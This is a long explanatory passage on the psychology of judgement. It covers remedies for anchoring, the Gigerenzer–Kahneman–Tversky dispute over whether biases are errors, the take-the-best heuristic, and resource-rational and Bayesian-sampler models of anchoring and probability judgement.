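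Whether people update too much or too little depends on how strong the evidence is and how far their starting point was from even odds, so a judge or doctor may do either.

### Scientists and access codes

Scientists judge one another's work when they review papers, award grants and appoint colleagues. In Bornmann and Ganser's follow-up survey, published in 2025, scientists had to compare their rating of a paper with the random access code instead of just typing the code in.

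In the survey, 12,041 scientists used a scale from 1 to 100 to rate papers they had cited. The papers were all from 2010 and among the most cited in their fields. Some scientists saw a randomly chosen access code between 1 and 99, some saw the paper's citation count, and some saw no number. Bornmann and Ganser compared scientists who had rated the same paper, so differences in quality between papers could not explain the results.

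A code 10 points higher raised the average rating by about 1 point, so moving from the lowest code to the highest would add nearly 10 points, or a little over half a standard deviation. This effect is much weaker than in the wheel-of-fortune or dice experiments, as we might expect from people who knew something about what they were rating. But those who knew the paper well were no less susceptible than those who barely remembered it.

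The first survey did not ask for this comparison and found no effect, so the new result supports the idea that people must consider a number explicitly before it anchors them. Only 2.8 per cent of the scientists contacted took part, so the survey is a poor guide to the size of the effect among scientists in general. The low response rate is less of a problem for showing that the effect exists, because participants received their codes at random.

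Citation counts, though more relevant than a random code, had no significant effect. Bornmann and Ganser took this as a sign that the counts reflect quality the raters had already recognised. Comparing people who rated the same paper was also unlikely to reveal an effect, because a paper's true citation count cannot vary between raters as freely as a random number can. Across different papers, higher counts went with slightly higher ratings.

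### What helps

Warning people about anchoring does little by itself. Mussweiler and colleagues describe experiments in which neither a prize for the best estimate nor an explanation of the bias and its direction removed the effect. Bornmann and Ganser told half the scientists who saw a code that it was meant as an anchor. Among those who were told, a code 10 points higher still raised ratings by 0.7 points, which is not clearly different from the 1.0-point rise among those who were not.

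Thinking of reasons against the anchor works better. In an experiment published in 2000, Mussweiler, Strack and Tim Pfeiffer took a used car to German mechanics and dealers and suggested a high or low price for it. The suggestion had much less influence on the estimates of experts who were first asked for reasons against that price. The method makes sense on most accounts of anchoring, because it could bring neglected facts to mind or keep people from stopping at the first price that seems plausible. It is less useful when the anchor is a good estimate, because arguing against it may push people away from the truth.

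People may need to think of the reasons themselves. Englich describes an experiment in which the defence presented either strong or weak arguments in the shoplifting case. Participants could tell which arguments were strong, but the arguments did not affect their sentences, whereas the prosecutor's demand did.

Evidence about the effect of a competing number is mixed. A discussion on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy concludes that such counter-anchors are ineffective because people settle on one of the available numbers. In the legal meta-analysis, an opposing number was associated with weaker anchoring in one type of study and stronger anchoring in the other. Imhoff and Nickolaus tested the effect more directly. Their law students tended to follow one side or the other, but a low demand from the defence still reduced the average sentence. An individual defendant may therefore face a sentence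 that is shorter on average but less predictable.

Another approach is to give courts a relevant anchor, and Palo Alto University's summary of the meta-analysis mentions telling them the average award in similar cases. A legal limit on damages is riskier, because courts may treat it as a suggestion and award more than they otherwise would. The summary adds that making people aware of anchoring, or accountable for their accuracy, has had some success in legal experiments, but too few studies have tried either for the meta-analysis to assess them.

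The surest protection is to keep an irrelevant number from the person making the judgement, or at least to have them write down their own estimate before seeing it. This is harder in hospitals, because a triage note often contains something the doctor needs to know. A formal scoring rule does not fully solve the problem. The Wells score, which doctors use to decide whether to test for a clot in the lung, adds three points if the doctor thinks a clot is at least as likely as any other explanation, so a doctor who has already settled on heart failure will leave those points out.

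## Comparing cities: are the biases errors or well-adapted shortcuts?

To call a judge's sentence or a doctor's diagnosis biased, a critic needs a standard for what it should have been. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, Gigerenzer (1991) argued that Kahneman and Tversky had often used the wrong standard, so many of their "biases" were not errors. He also argued that their heuristics were too vague to explain people's answers. They replied in 1996, and he responded in the same issue of the journal with *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (Gigerenzer, 1996). His alternative became known as ecological rationality, the view that psychologists should judge a heuristic by how well it fits the environment in which people use it.

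### Do the rules of probability apply to single events?

Statisticians disagree about what a probability is. Bayesians treat it as a degree of belief, which a person can have about anything, while frequentists treat it as how often something happens in a long series of cases. The frequentist Richard von Mises wrote that the "probability of death" of one particular person had no meaning. Linda is one particular person, so for a strict frequentist, the conjunction rule does not apply to whether she is a bank teller.

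Gigerenzer made the same argument about overconfidence. In a typical experiment, people say whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants, then how confident they are in the answer. In two experiments with 80 and 97 people, confidence averaged 67 and 72 per cent, while 52 and 56 per cent of the answers were correct. But when the same people estimated how many of the last 50 questions they had got right, their estimates were within about 4 percentage points of the truth. Gigerenzer concluded that confidence in single answers cannot be meaningfully compared with a long-run frequency.

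Kahneman and Tversky replied that most of these experiments had told people to match their confidence to their expected accuracy, so those who didn't had made some kind of mistake. A patient whose surgeon is 99 per cent confident of a full recovery would be upset to learn that predictions the surgeon makes with that much confidence come true only 75 per cent of the time. Asking people how many answers they got right does not always produce accurate estimates either. In a German study of psychology students, 72 per cent of answers were correct and confidence averaged 81 per cent, but the students estimated that they had got only 63 per cent right.

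The two sides also disagreed about how much of the research the argument affects. Kahneman and Tversky counted 12 biases in their 1974 article, two of which involved probabilities of single events. Gigerenzer counted 13, five of which did. By either count, most were other kinds of error, such as misjudging how often a letter appears in a text.

Even for single events, some comparisons seem to have a right answer. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that a person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, and that most people would call the opposite claim false, not meaningless. Gigerenzer answered that if a patient is close to death, a sensible person might say "within a week", taking the alternative to be the rest of the year. But this changes the question, and does not show that the rule fails when the question is taken literally. Bets are also a problem for his argument, because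 a bet on Linda being a feminist bank teller can win only if a bet on her being a bank teller also wins, whatever "probability" means. The frequentist argument is therefore a weak defence of the Linda answers, and the claim that people misunderstood the question is a better one.

### Does the content of a problem change the right answer?

Gigerenzer's second argument was that psychologists chose a rule first and then wrote a story around it, assuming that the story didn't affect the right answer. He compared two problems with the same structure. In the first, a car buyer knows that Volvos have lasted longer than Saabs in a survey of several hundred cars, and then hears that a neighbour's new Volvo has broken down. One more case should hardly matter. In the second, a parent in a jungle knows that the river has killed one child in 100 years and falls from trees have killed a dozen, and then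 hears that a crocodile ate a neighbour's child yesterday. The river would still look safer with one more death added to the record, but a sensible parent would suspect that crocodiles have moved in and that the old record no longer applies.

He applied the same reasoning to a well-known medical problem. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it wrongly gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. What is the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease? Of 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School, almost half said 95 per cent, and only 18 per cent gave the supposedly correct answer of 2 per cent.

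The 2 per cent assumes that the test never misses a case and that the person was a random member of the population. Among 1,000 such people, one sick person and about 50 healthy ones test positive, so the chance is 1 in 51. But doctors usually test people who have symptoms. If a doctor thought before the test that the disease was as likely as not, the answer would be:

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 95 per cent

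This shows the answer depends on assumptions, but it is a generous reading of what the Harvard group did. They were told to assume they knew nothing about the person's symptoms, which makes 50 per cent an odd starting point for a disease this rare. They may have just subtracted 5 from 100. When other researchers restated the problem in numbers of people and supplied the missing details, 76 per cent of Stanford students got it right.

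Kahneman and Tversky mostly replied to a different charge, that they thought *heuristics* worked the same way whatever a problem's content. They had never believed this, and their own experiments showed that different wordings could lead people to different heuristics. Gigerenzer complained, fairly, that they had not answered his point about *standards*. He later added (Gigerenzer, 2001) that a question about one event leaves people to decide which group of cases it belongs to. A patient who hears that a drug has a 30 per cent chance of causing headaches might expect them in 30 patients out of 100, or on 3 days out of 10.

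The philosopher Peter Vranas thought the two sides had misunderstood each other. Kahneman and Tversky had accused Gigerenzer of "normative agnosticism", meaning that he refused to apply any standard to judgements about single events. Vranas argued in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* that Gigerenzer's main point was much less extreme. Gigerenzer accepted that such standards could exist, but objected that researchers had taken a particular one for granted.

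That objection is reasonable, but it has to be made one problem at a time. A critic who thinks people sensibly interpreted a question differently should specify that interpretation and test whether it predicts their answers. For the Linda problem, alternative interpretations tested this way explained some of the apparent errors but left many unexplained.

### Are the heuristics too vague to test?

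Gigerenzer also complained that researchers could attach the labels "representativeness", "availability" and "anchoring" to almost any result. For example, a psychologist can invoke representativeness when people neglect base rates and anchoring when they stay too close to them.

Gigerenzer thought that some explanations only restated the finding. In the engineer-and-lawyer problem, a sketch's similarity to an engineer is roughly the likelihood in Bayes's rule, which is how probable the sketch would be if the person were an engineer. Saying that people judge by similarity therefore just means that they use the likelihood and not the base rate, which is the result that needed explaining.

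This is a fair criticism of that experiment taken alone. It is less convincing for Tom W., where separate groups judged similarity and probability. The same idea also explains a different mistake, in the Linda problem, so it does more than rename one error. Linda's description fits a larger share of feminist bank tellers than of bank tellers in general, so people who judge only by fit will rank the conjunction higher.

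Kahneman and Tversky denied that they needed a precise model of each heuristic. They compared their heuristics to the Gestalt principles of perception, such as the principle that people see similar shapes as a group. These principles do not specify what people will see in every picture, but they long outlived early attempts to model them. Gigerenzer replied that a theory can fail by being wrong or by being indeterminate, and that being indeterminate may be worse, because nobody can disprove or improve an indeterminate theory.

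Kahneman and Frederick's 2002 definition of attribute substitution answers part of this objection. Anyone who claims a substitution has to name a heuristic attribute that others can measure, so particular claims can be tested. But the general idea is almost impossible to refute, because there is no finite list of heuristic attributes, and a psychologist whose first candidate fails can always suggest another.

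Several kinds of result would count against a particular claim about substitution. The plainest is that people's judgements don't follow the heuristic attribute when it and the target attribute point to different answers. Changing the heuristic attribute might also leave the judgement unchanged, as it did in the large replications of the assertiveness experiment. A rival explanation might predict the answers better, as compressed frequencies did for German letters. Or people might make full use of information that the heuristic attribute leaves out, as German students did with football teams' past results. Some claims about substitution have failed. Naming the attribute before collecting the answers guards against endlessly proposing new candidates.

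### Hamburg or Cologne?

Gigerenzer wanted models that specify each step a person takes. His best-known example is take-the-best, a rule for deciding which of two things scores higher on some measure. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, tested it on the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, using nine yes-or-no facts, or cues, about each.

Cues differ in validity, which is how often they point to the larger city:

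validity = pairs in which the city with the feature is larger / pairs in which only one city has the feature

If only one of two cities has a football team in the top league, for example, that city is larger 87 per cent of the time. The rule works as follows:

1. If you recognise only one of the cities, choose it. If you recognise neither, guess.
2. If you recognise both, consider the most valid cue that you have not yet tried.
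3. If you know that one city has the feature, and the other lacks it or you are unsure, stop and choose the first city.
4. Otherwise go back to step 2. If you run out of cues, guess.

The table applies it to Hamburg and Cologne.

| Cue | Validity (%) | Hamburg | Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 100 | No | No |
| Has hosted an exposition | 91 | Yes | Yes |
| Team in the top football league | 87 | Yes | Yes |
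| On the Intercity rail network | 78 | Yes | Yes |
| State capital | 77 | Yes | No |
| One-letter code on licence plates | 75 | No | Yes |
| University | 71 | Yes | Yes |
| In the industrial belt | 56 | No | No |
| In the former East Germany | 51 | No | No |

Someone who knows all these facts gets no help from the first four cues, stops at the fifth and chooses Hamburg. This is correct, since Hamburg had about 1.65 million inhabitants and Cologne 0.95 million. The person never considers the licence plates, which favour Cologne. Someone who instead counted each city's features would find five for both and have to guess.

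Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people who recognised anywhere from none to all of the cities and knew anywhere from none to all of the facts about them. Each simulated person judged all 3,403 pairs. One competing method was multiple regression, a standard statistical technique that gives each cue a weight and allows for overlap between cues.

| Method | Average correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
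| Take-the-best | 65.8 |
| Counting features, weighted by validity | 65.8 |
| Multiple regression | 65.7 |
| Counting features | 65.6 |
| Take-the-best, but with cues in random order | 64.7 |
| Adding points for features and subtracting them for missing ones, weighted by validity | 62.3 |

Take-the-best essentially tied with regression, while looking up an average of 5.9 pieces of information per pair instead of 20. The order of the cues contributed only about one percentage point. The method at the bottom of the table did worst because it sometimes chose a city the person had never heard of over one they knew. Its disadvantage vanished when Gigerenzer and Goldstein made it follow step 1 too.

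Recognition helps because people are more likely to have heard of larger cities. When 26 students in Chicago recognised only one of two German cities, it was the larger one about 80 per cent of the time. Someone who recognises half the cities and knows nothing else about them can use recognition for about half the pairs and must guess the rest, which gives 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 65 per cent correct. Someone who recognises every city but knows nothing else about them must guess every pair and gets 50 per cent.

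A good rule of this kind still makes predictable errors. Nuremberg had hosted an exposition and Duisburg had not, so take-the-best picks Nuremberg as the larger city, but Duisburg had about 42,000 more people. A psychologist who tested people using this rule only on such pairs would conclude that they judge city sizes badly, even if the same people would do fairly well on random pairs. Kahneman and Tversky always said that heuristics are often useful, but their experiments concentrated on cases where heuristics give wrong answers and did not measure how well they work in ordinary cases.

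### Why ignoring information can help

The 1996 competition did not test prediction from small samples, because the regression already had the true populations of all the cities and take-the-best had the true order of the cues. In ordinary life, people have to learn which cues to trust from limited experience. That should favour simple rules, for a reason that statisticians express in this equation:

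expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

"Bias" here means how far a method's average estimate, over many samples, would be from the truth. Variance is how much the estimates change from one sample to the next, and noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict. A flexible method can fit almost any pattern, so it has little bias, but it also fits accidents of the sample. In a sample of ten cities, the only two with universities might happen to be small, and a regression fitted to that sample would then give lower population estimates for cities with universities.

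Suppose a flexible method has no bias, and a simple one is 15 units too low on average, however much data it has. The simple method's estimates vary much less. The table leaves out the noise, which is the same for both, and assumes that ten times as much data cuts the variance to a tenth.

| Method | Bias² | Variance, small sample | Error, small sample | Variance, ten times the data | Error, ten times the data |
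|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 0 | 900 | 900 | 90 | 90 |
| Simple | 225 | 100 | 325 | 10 | 235 |

The simple method predicts more accurately when there is little data, but less accurately when there is more. The same trade-off arises when choosing the larger of two cities, although the equation does not apply exactly because the choice is not a numerical estimate. In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein set up the methods on half of each of 20 data sets and tested them on the other half. Regression fitted the first halves better, but take-the-best predicted the second halves better.

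Later work narrowed the claims for take-the-best. It did well in simulations, but not noticeably better than neural networks or methods that compare a city with remembered examples. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love found in 2018 that giving some information less weight usually predicted better than ignoring it. Simple rules may therefore succeed because they limit the influence of weak evidence, and a person who could do that without discarding the evidence would do better still.

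How often people use the rule is also in doubt. Gigerenzer and Goldstein reported that people chose the city they recognised 90 to 100 per cent of the time, even after learning facts that pointed the other way. But Daniel Oppenheimer showed in 2003 that students often judged an invented city to be larger than a nearby town they knew was small. In another 2003 study, Ben Newell and colleagues let people buy information before choosing between shares, and only a minority consistently followed all the steps of take-the-best.

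Take-the-best also does not replace the heuristics it was meant to improve on. It explains choices between two options when a person knows several facts about each, but not why a random number changes an estimate of a river's length or why people judge a conjunction more probable than one of its parts.

### Whose reasoning sets the standard?

In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen had gone further than Gigerenzer, arguing that no experiment could show people to be irrational, because the standards of good reasoning ultimately come from ordinary people's considered intuitions, much as the rules of grammar come from how people speak. In his view, when people break a supposed rule, either they have made a slip, they lack some specialised mathematics, or the researcher has the wrong rule. Gigerenzer agreed that researchers had applied some rules too widely, but did not accept that everyone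 is able to reason rationally in every situation.

Cohen defends people's underlying competence more than their answers. Most of the graduate students Tversky and Kahneman interviewed about the Linda problem agreed, on reflection, that they had been wrong. Their first answer was therefore a lapse by Cohen's own standard, and a lapse that most people make in the same direction is still a bias in Kahneman and Tversky's sense.

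Stanovich and West reasoned that if the textbook answer to a problem is the better one, people with more cognitive ability should give it more often. In work they brought together in 2000, they found this pattern for many problems, including Linda, but not for some base-rate problems. That supports treating the conjunction fallacy as a real error, but being more cautious about calling base-rate neglect one. The argument is not conclusive, because students who do well in tests may also be better at guessing what a tester wants.

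In 2002 the philosophers Richard Samuels, Stephen Stich and Michael Bishop argued that the two camps disagreed much less than they said. Rhetoric aside, Kahneman and Tversky's side claimed that people make systematic errors on many problems, and Gigerenzer's side claimed that people reason well on many problems when the information comes in a suitable form. Both claims can be true. Kahneman and Tversky had made a similar point in 1996, writing that there was "less psychological substance" to the disagreement than it seemed. The remaining dispute is partly about emphasis, but it has practical consequences. If the way a problem is presented makes people reason badly, changing the presentation may help more than warning them about their biases.

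### Learning from experience or from a description

Psychologists' view of human judgement changed quickly. In 1967, Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach reviewed more than 160 experiments on how people estimate averages, correlations and probabilities, and concluded that probability theory was a good basis for models of how people reason. Seven years later, Tversky and Kahneman rejected that conclusion in *Science*. By August 2020, their article had been cited 15,159 times in one database, and the earlier review 497 times. Gigerenzer (2018) complained that behavioural economists, who drew on the newer research, had set out to add psychology to economics but ended up portraying psychology as the source of irrationality.

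Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, argued that a change in experimental method helped change views of human rationality. In the older experiments, people typically learned by experience. Edwards had trained in perception research, where people respond to long series of sights or sounds, and his participants likewise saw a sequence of chips and revised their opinion as they went. In the newer experiments, people usually read a short description of the relevant facts. Lejarraga and Hertwig analysed 604 experiments on Bayesian reasoning, the probability of combined events, anchoring and the effects of wording on choices, and found that written descriptions had dominated since 1974.

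This is good evidence that the methods changed, but weaker evidence that the change explains the different conclusions, because researchers also began to ask different questions and to interpret similar results less favourably. Edwards, for example, wrote in 1961 that people's departures from the statistical answer were "in the proper directions, though they are not always the proper amounts", but he still called people fairly good statisticians.

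Experience does not reliably remove errors, either. Loren and Jean Chapman showed people a series of patients' drawings together with their diagnoses. People saw links that did not exist, such as one between paranoia and drawings with peculiar eyes, and missed real ones. Kahneman and Tversky also cited Gluck and Bower's disease experiment. But Gigerenzer pointed out that Gluck and Bower had described the base rates as underused rather than ignored, and that a later replication found no conclusive evidence of systematic neglect of base rates.

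Kahneman and Tversky also cited basketball fans' belief in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just scored is more likely to score again, as an illusion that survives long experience of the game. In 2018, Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo showed that a statistical flaw in the original analysis had hidden such streaks, and that the same data supported the fans once they corrected it. Fans may still exaggerate the effect, but the researchers had judged their belief against a faulty standard.

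Descriptions and experience can also lead to opposite errors. In 2004, Hertwig and colleagues compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who learned them by drawing sample outcomes. Those who read the odds chose as if they gave rare outcomes too much weight, while those who drew samples chose as if they gave them too little. This is partly because small samples often contain no rare outcomes. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble has a 48 per cent chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing an outcome that occurs one time in ten. That person may misjudge the gamble even if they reason correctly from the sample.

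## Stopping early: anchoring as a good use of limited time

Someone who has drawn only seven outcomes from a gamble could learn more by drawing again, but each draw takes time, and so does thinking longer about a river's length. Supporters of resource rationality, a view related to ecological rationality, judge a mental procedure by weighing its accuracy against the time and effort it takes.

In 2018, the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman applied this view to anchoring. They proposed that people start at the anchor and refine their estimate in small mental steps. Every step takes about the same time, but the early steps remove most of the bias and later ones remove less and less. Eventually another step would improve the estimate too little to be worth the time, so a sensible person stops while the estimate is still too close to the anchor.

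### When to stop

A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose an estimate starts with a bias of *b*, each step leaves a fraction *r* of the remaining bias, and each step costs *c*, measured in the same units as the bias. After *t* steps:

total cost = *b* × *r*ᵗ + *c* × *t*

The table uses a starting bias of 40 and steps that each leave 80 per cent of the bias.

| Steps | Remaining bias | Total cost at 1 per step | Total cost at 2 per step |
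|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 16.4 | 20.4 | 24.4 |
| 7 | 8.4 | 15.4 | 22.4 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 14.3 | 24.3 |
| 15 | 1.4 | 16.4 | 31.4 |

If each step carries a penalty equal to 1 unit of bias, ten steps are best and leave a bias of about 4.3. The tenth step removes 1.07 units of bias, but an eleventh would remove only 0.86. If the penalty is 2 units, seven steps are best and leave a bias of about 8.4.

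### How the full model works

People do not know how far their estimate is from the right answer, so the full model assumes they only have a sense of how plausible each value is. At each step, they consider a random change to their current estimate, up or down. They accept it if the new value is more plausible, and sometimes even if it is less plausible. For example, a value half as plausible as the current one has a 50 per cent chance of being accepted. Statisticians use the same procedure, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, to draw samples from distributions that are too complicated to calculate with directly.

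A single step can therefore move the estimate the wrong way, and the bias shrinks only on average. After enough steps, the starting point no longer matters, but the estimate is then a random draw from the person's beliefs rather than their best guess. It can still be wrong, either by chance or because the beliefs are wrong.

People in the model also use the same number of steps for every anchor, chosen to work well on average for the questions they face. In the simplified version, someone who chose the best number of steps for a starting bias of 80 would take 13 and leave a bias of 4.4, almost the same as from a starting bias of 40. Someone who always took ten steps would leave 8.6, twice as much as from 40. A fixed number of steps fits the evidence better, because anchoring effects generally grow as anchors become more distant, though they level off for absurd ones.

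Like Simmons and colleagues' account, the model implies that paying people for accuracy does little to reduce anchoring when they are very unsure of the answer. Values on either side of the anchor then seem about equally plausible to them, so extra steps mostly move their estimate back and forth.

Lieder and colleagues fitted the model to Jacowitz and Kahneman's 15 questions. The model gave an average anchoring index of 0.53, compared with 0.48 in the data, and its predictions for individual questions had a correlation of 0.62 with the results.

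### Predicting when a bus will leave

In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018), the same four researchers tested whether people adjust less when saving time matters more, and adjust more when avoiding errors matters more. Online participants predicted when a commuter would get on a bus. They saw the timetable, the time the commuter reached the stop, and the bus's departure times on ten earlier days. The commuter sometimes missed the first bus and had to take the second.

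Participants could earn up to 100 points per prediction and later exchanged their points for a small bonus. Each person worked under four sets of rules, with a penalty for time (30 points per second), a penalty for error (10 points per unit), both, or neither. There was no deadline.

The first experiment had 24 participants after exclusions and used no anchor. The second had 43, who first said whether the commuter would leave before or after a given time. That time, the anchor, was three minutes after the scheduled departure of either the first or the second bus. The researchers inferred from the pattern of predictions where people's estimates had started and what percentage of the distance to the true departure time they had covered.

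| Penalties | Distance covered, no anchor given (%) | Distance covered, anchor given (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 43.6 | 30.0 |
| Error only | 57.8 | 44.4 |
| Time only | 19.6 | 24.5 |
| Both | 42.5 | 32.0 |

In both experiments, people adjusted significantly less when time was costly and significantly more when errors were costly. The high anchor also led to later predictions than the low one, with averages of 12.1 and 10.0 minutes.

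Some of this pattern would appear without any anchoring. The true departure time varied at random, so even the best possible forecast would be too late when the bus happened to leave early and too early when it left late. The percentages in the table are therefore a doubtful measure of how far people moved from a starting point. The differences between rows are better evidence, because the buses were equally unpredictable under all four sets of rules.

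But people had little reason to try when errors carried no penalty. If only time was penalised, the best strategy was to click anywhere immediately. The most informative comparison is between the two rows with a penalty for error, where adding a penalty for time reduced the distance covered from 57.8 to 42.5 per cent in the first experiment and from 44.4 to 32.0 per cent in the second. This fits the model, although people would produce the same result if they were just less attentive when hurried.

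The provided anchors also had a weak effect. If the two buses were 20 minutes apart, as in the researchers' example timetable, the anchoring index would be only about 0.1. The inferred starting points were 9.7 and 12.7 minutes after the first bus was due, far from the anchors of 3 and 23 minutes. Either most people did not start from the number they were given, or the method could not recover where they started.

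### Is it really anchoring?

Röseler and colleagues objected that the bus task differs so much from ordinary anchoring tasks that it is hard to tell whether its effects are anchoring. They also noted that none of the earlier tests of time and anchoring, including this one, was preregistered. Those tests also gave conflicting results. Time pressure strengthened anchoring when people judged the feelings of characters in stories, but not when consumers judged prices.

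Lieder and colleagues had deliberately departed from the usual task. When people misjudge the length of a river, the error may come from the anchor or from mistaken beliefs about rivers, so the researchers controlled what people knew by giving everyone the same bus records. The second experiment also included the standard comparison question. These are good reasons for the design, but they do not explain why the anchors had so little influence.

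Röseler and colleagues found no effect of time limits in their own four studies. However, a charge for every second gives people a reason to stop sooner, even if they would have finished within a time limit.

Other tests of limited time or effort have had mixed results. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* reports that the grogginess people feel when woken at night did not strengthen anchoring, although it presumably makes thinking harder. Mental load did strengthen anchoring in a large preregistered experiment by Schley and Weingarten.

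*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a more practical test, in which people assessed pathology samples with advice from an AI system. Their answers leaned towards the system's estimate, and more so under time pressure. The model predicts this, but the advice was meant to be informative, unlike the number on a wheel of fortune. Even someone who is not anchored can sensibly rely more on an adviser when they have less time to look for themselves.

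### Any stopping point can look optimal

If researchers can choose the penalty for each step of thinking after they see the results, they can make almost any behaviour look efficient. In the simplified version, stopping after four steps leaves a large bias of 16.4. Even so, four steps are the best choice if the penalty is 3.5 per step, and 20 steps are the best choice if it is 0.1.

The worry applies to the published simulations, which estimated the penalties for adjustment and error separately for different experiments. In one experiment, people adjusted from their own anchors either with or without a string of eight letters to remember. For the model to match the results, the penalty for each step of adjustment had to be 4.58 per cent of the penalty for a unit of error when people were remembering the letters, and 0.003 per cent when they were not. It is hard to believe that remembering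 eight letters increases the penalty for each step about 1,500 times.

Lieder and his colleagues acknowledged that their estimates varied a great deal. They replied that the exact numbers mean little, because many small steps can have the same effect as a few large ones, and that the direction of each prediction follows from the structure of the model. They also made some predictions without refitting everything. For example, they estimated how many extra steps people took when paid, using questions where people thought of the anchor themselves, and then applied those numbers to questions where the anchor was provided. The model correctly predicted that payment would make almost no difference on the second kind of question.

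The bus experiments are a stronger reply, because the researchers set the penalties for time and error beforehand and people responded in the predicted direction. But this doesn't show that people stopped at the best moment. When both penalties applied, another second of thought was worthwhile only if it would reduce the error by more than three units. A test of optimal stopping would have to measure how quickly each person's error falls and compare when they stopped with the best time to stop. Lieder and colleagues also pointed out that they had tried only two levels of each penalty, so people might just switch between a fast and a slow way of answering.

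Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, extended the approach to human cognition in general. Researchers state the problem a person faces, assume a set of mental operations and the time and effort these take, work out the best available procedure and compare it with what people do. If the two differ, they revise the assumptions. Revising assumptions is normal scientific practice, but it protects the claim that people are efficient unless researchers test the new assumptions on new data. *The Robustness of Anchoring in a Naturalistic VR-Based Task* mentions a similar possibility, that people who seem irrational may be doing well by some measure the experimenter has not noticed. No result could count against this unless someone specifies the measure.

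Some results are hard to explain with any account based on limited effort. Critics have pointed to the size-weight illusion, in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier, although people expect it to be lighter. If people ran out of time, their judgement should stay near that expectation, not move past the truth. Estimates that move away from an anchor, as in Röseler and colleagues' study of city distances, are a similar problem for the sampling model, under which the average estimate should lie between the anchor and what the person believes.

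The model also describes how people move from an anchor without explaining why they start from a random number in the first place. Lieder and his colleagues suggested that numbers in ordinary questions are usually relevant, and that people who know little about a subject would struggle to think of a better starting point. They accepted that whether people choose anchors sensibly is still an open question.

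### Probability judgements from a few mental samples

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, used mental sampling to explain a different set of errors, those people make when judging probabilities. Suppose someone at a fair wonders how likely they are to knock a coconut off its stand with one throw. They can remember or imagine a few throws and count the successes. But if they imagine only one throw and it succeeds, going by the count alone they would estimate that success is certain, which is too extreme.

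Zhu and his colleagues proposed that people correct for this by adding the same small amount, β, to the number of successes and the number of failures:

estimated probability = (successes + β) / (samples + 2β)

If β is 1, one success in one imagined throw gives an estimate of two-thirds. The value of β depends on how common the person expects extreme probabilities to be. If all probabilities are equally likely beforehand, 1 is the correct value, and the correction reduces the average squared error of an estimate from a single sample by two-thirds.

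Gaining this accuracy can make the answers inconsistent with one another. Suppose the imagined throw hits the coconut and knocks it off. The estimated probability of a hit is then two-thirds, and so is the estimated probability of a hit that knocks the coconut off. The estimated probability of a hit that leaves it standing is one-third. The last two should add up to two-thirds, the probability of a hit, but they add up to 1.

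On average, this model gives the same estimates for single events as the noise explanation of the conjunction fallacy. With eight samples and β at 1, a true probability of 5 per cent leads to an average estimate of 14 per cent. To explain why people often rate a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts, Zhu and colleagues suggested that checking two statements takes longer, so people draw fewer samples. With only three samples, a conjunction with a true probability of 4 per cent gets an average estimate of 22.4 per cent. The two answers together break the conjunction rule, even though the correction is reasonable for each question separately.

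The two models make different predictions about conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost on an icy day. Zhu and colleagues asked 59 students about icy and frosty weather and about "normal" and "typical" weather. They combined the answers into eight sums that should each average zero under the noise model. Seven averages differed from zero, all in the direction the Bayesian sampler predicted. The Bayesian sampler also best accounted for the average answers of 40 students, compared with 18 for the noise model.

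A second experiment, with 84 students and less closely related kinds of weather, was less decisive. The Bayesian sampler still fitted the average answers better for 52 of the students. But when Zhu and colleagues compared the full spread of individual answers, the noise model did better if they assumed people could draw 24 or more samples. The two models also share a weakness. Both give the same average estimates for conjunctions, so neither easily explains why adding feminism to Linda's description causes more errors than adding an equally probable but irrelevant fact.

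Later models explain estimates and probabilities in more similar ways. In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023) used one sampling process to account for estimates, choices, confidence and response times. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes a model of learning in which people stop sampling once they meet a set criterion. If they stop after only a few samples, they tend to repeat their previous answer, or stay near an anchor if an experimenter has supplied one. Stopping early therefore leads to different errors depending on where the person starts.

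### Efficient, wrong and open to improvement

A procedure can be efficient on average and still give a wrong answer in a particular case. Anchoring is still a bias in Tversky and Kahneman's sense, because the estimates depart systematically from the true value, although Lieder and colleagues wrote that it "might not be a cognitive bias after all". The person who sensibly stops after ten steps still has an estimate 4.3 units off, though the efficiency of stopping may be a reason not to blame them for the error.

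Even when people stop at an efficient point, help could still improve their estimates. The best stopping point depends on where a person starts and the time penalty for each step, and other people can change both. If a calculator or a table of similar cases cut the penalty per step from 1 to 0.25, the best choice would be 16 steps, which would leave a bias of only 1.1. If people always take ten steps, an anchor half as far from the truth leaves half the bias.

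*Pause before action* proposes a simpler aid, a short wait before answering. It uses the sampling model to simulate people judging whether more than half of a grid is black. A wait gives people time for more steps, but the extra time still counts against them. In the simplified version, requiring 15 steps instead of ten reduces the bias from 4.3 to 1.4 but raises the combined penalty for bias and time from 14.3 to 16.4.

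That calculation assumes that the person who does the thinking also suffers from the error. But when a judge stops early to save a few minutes, the defendant may serve extra months. If each unit of bias were weighted five times as heavily to reflect the harm to the defendant, the best number of steps would rise from 10 to 17, and the remaining bias would fall to 0.9.
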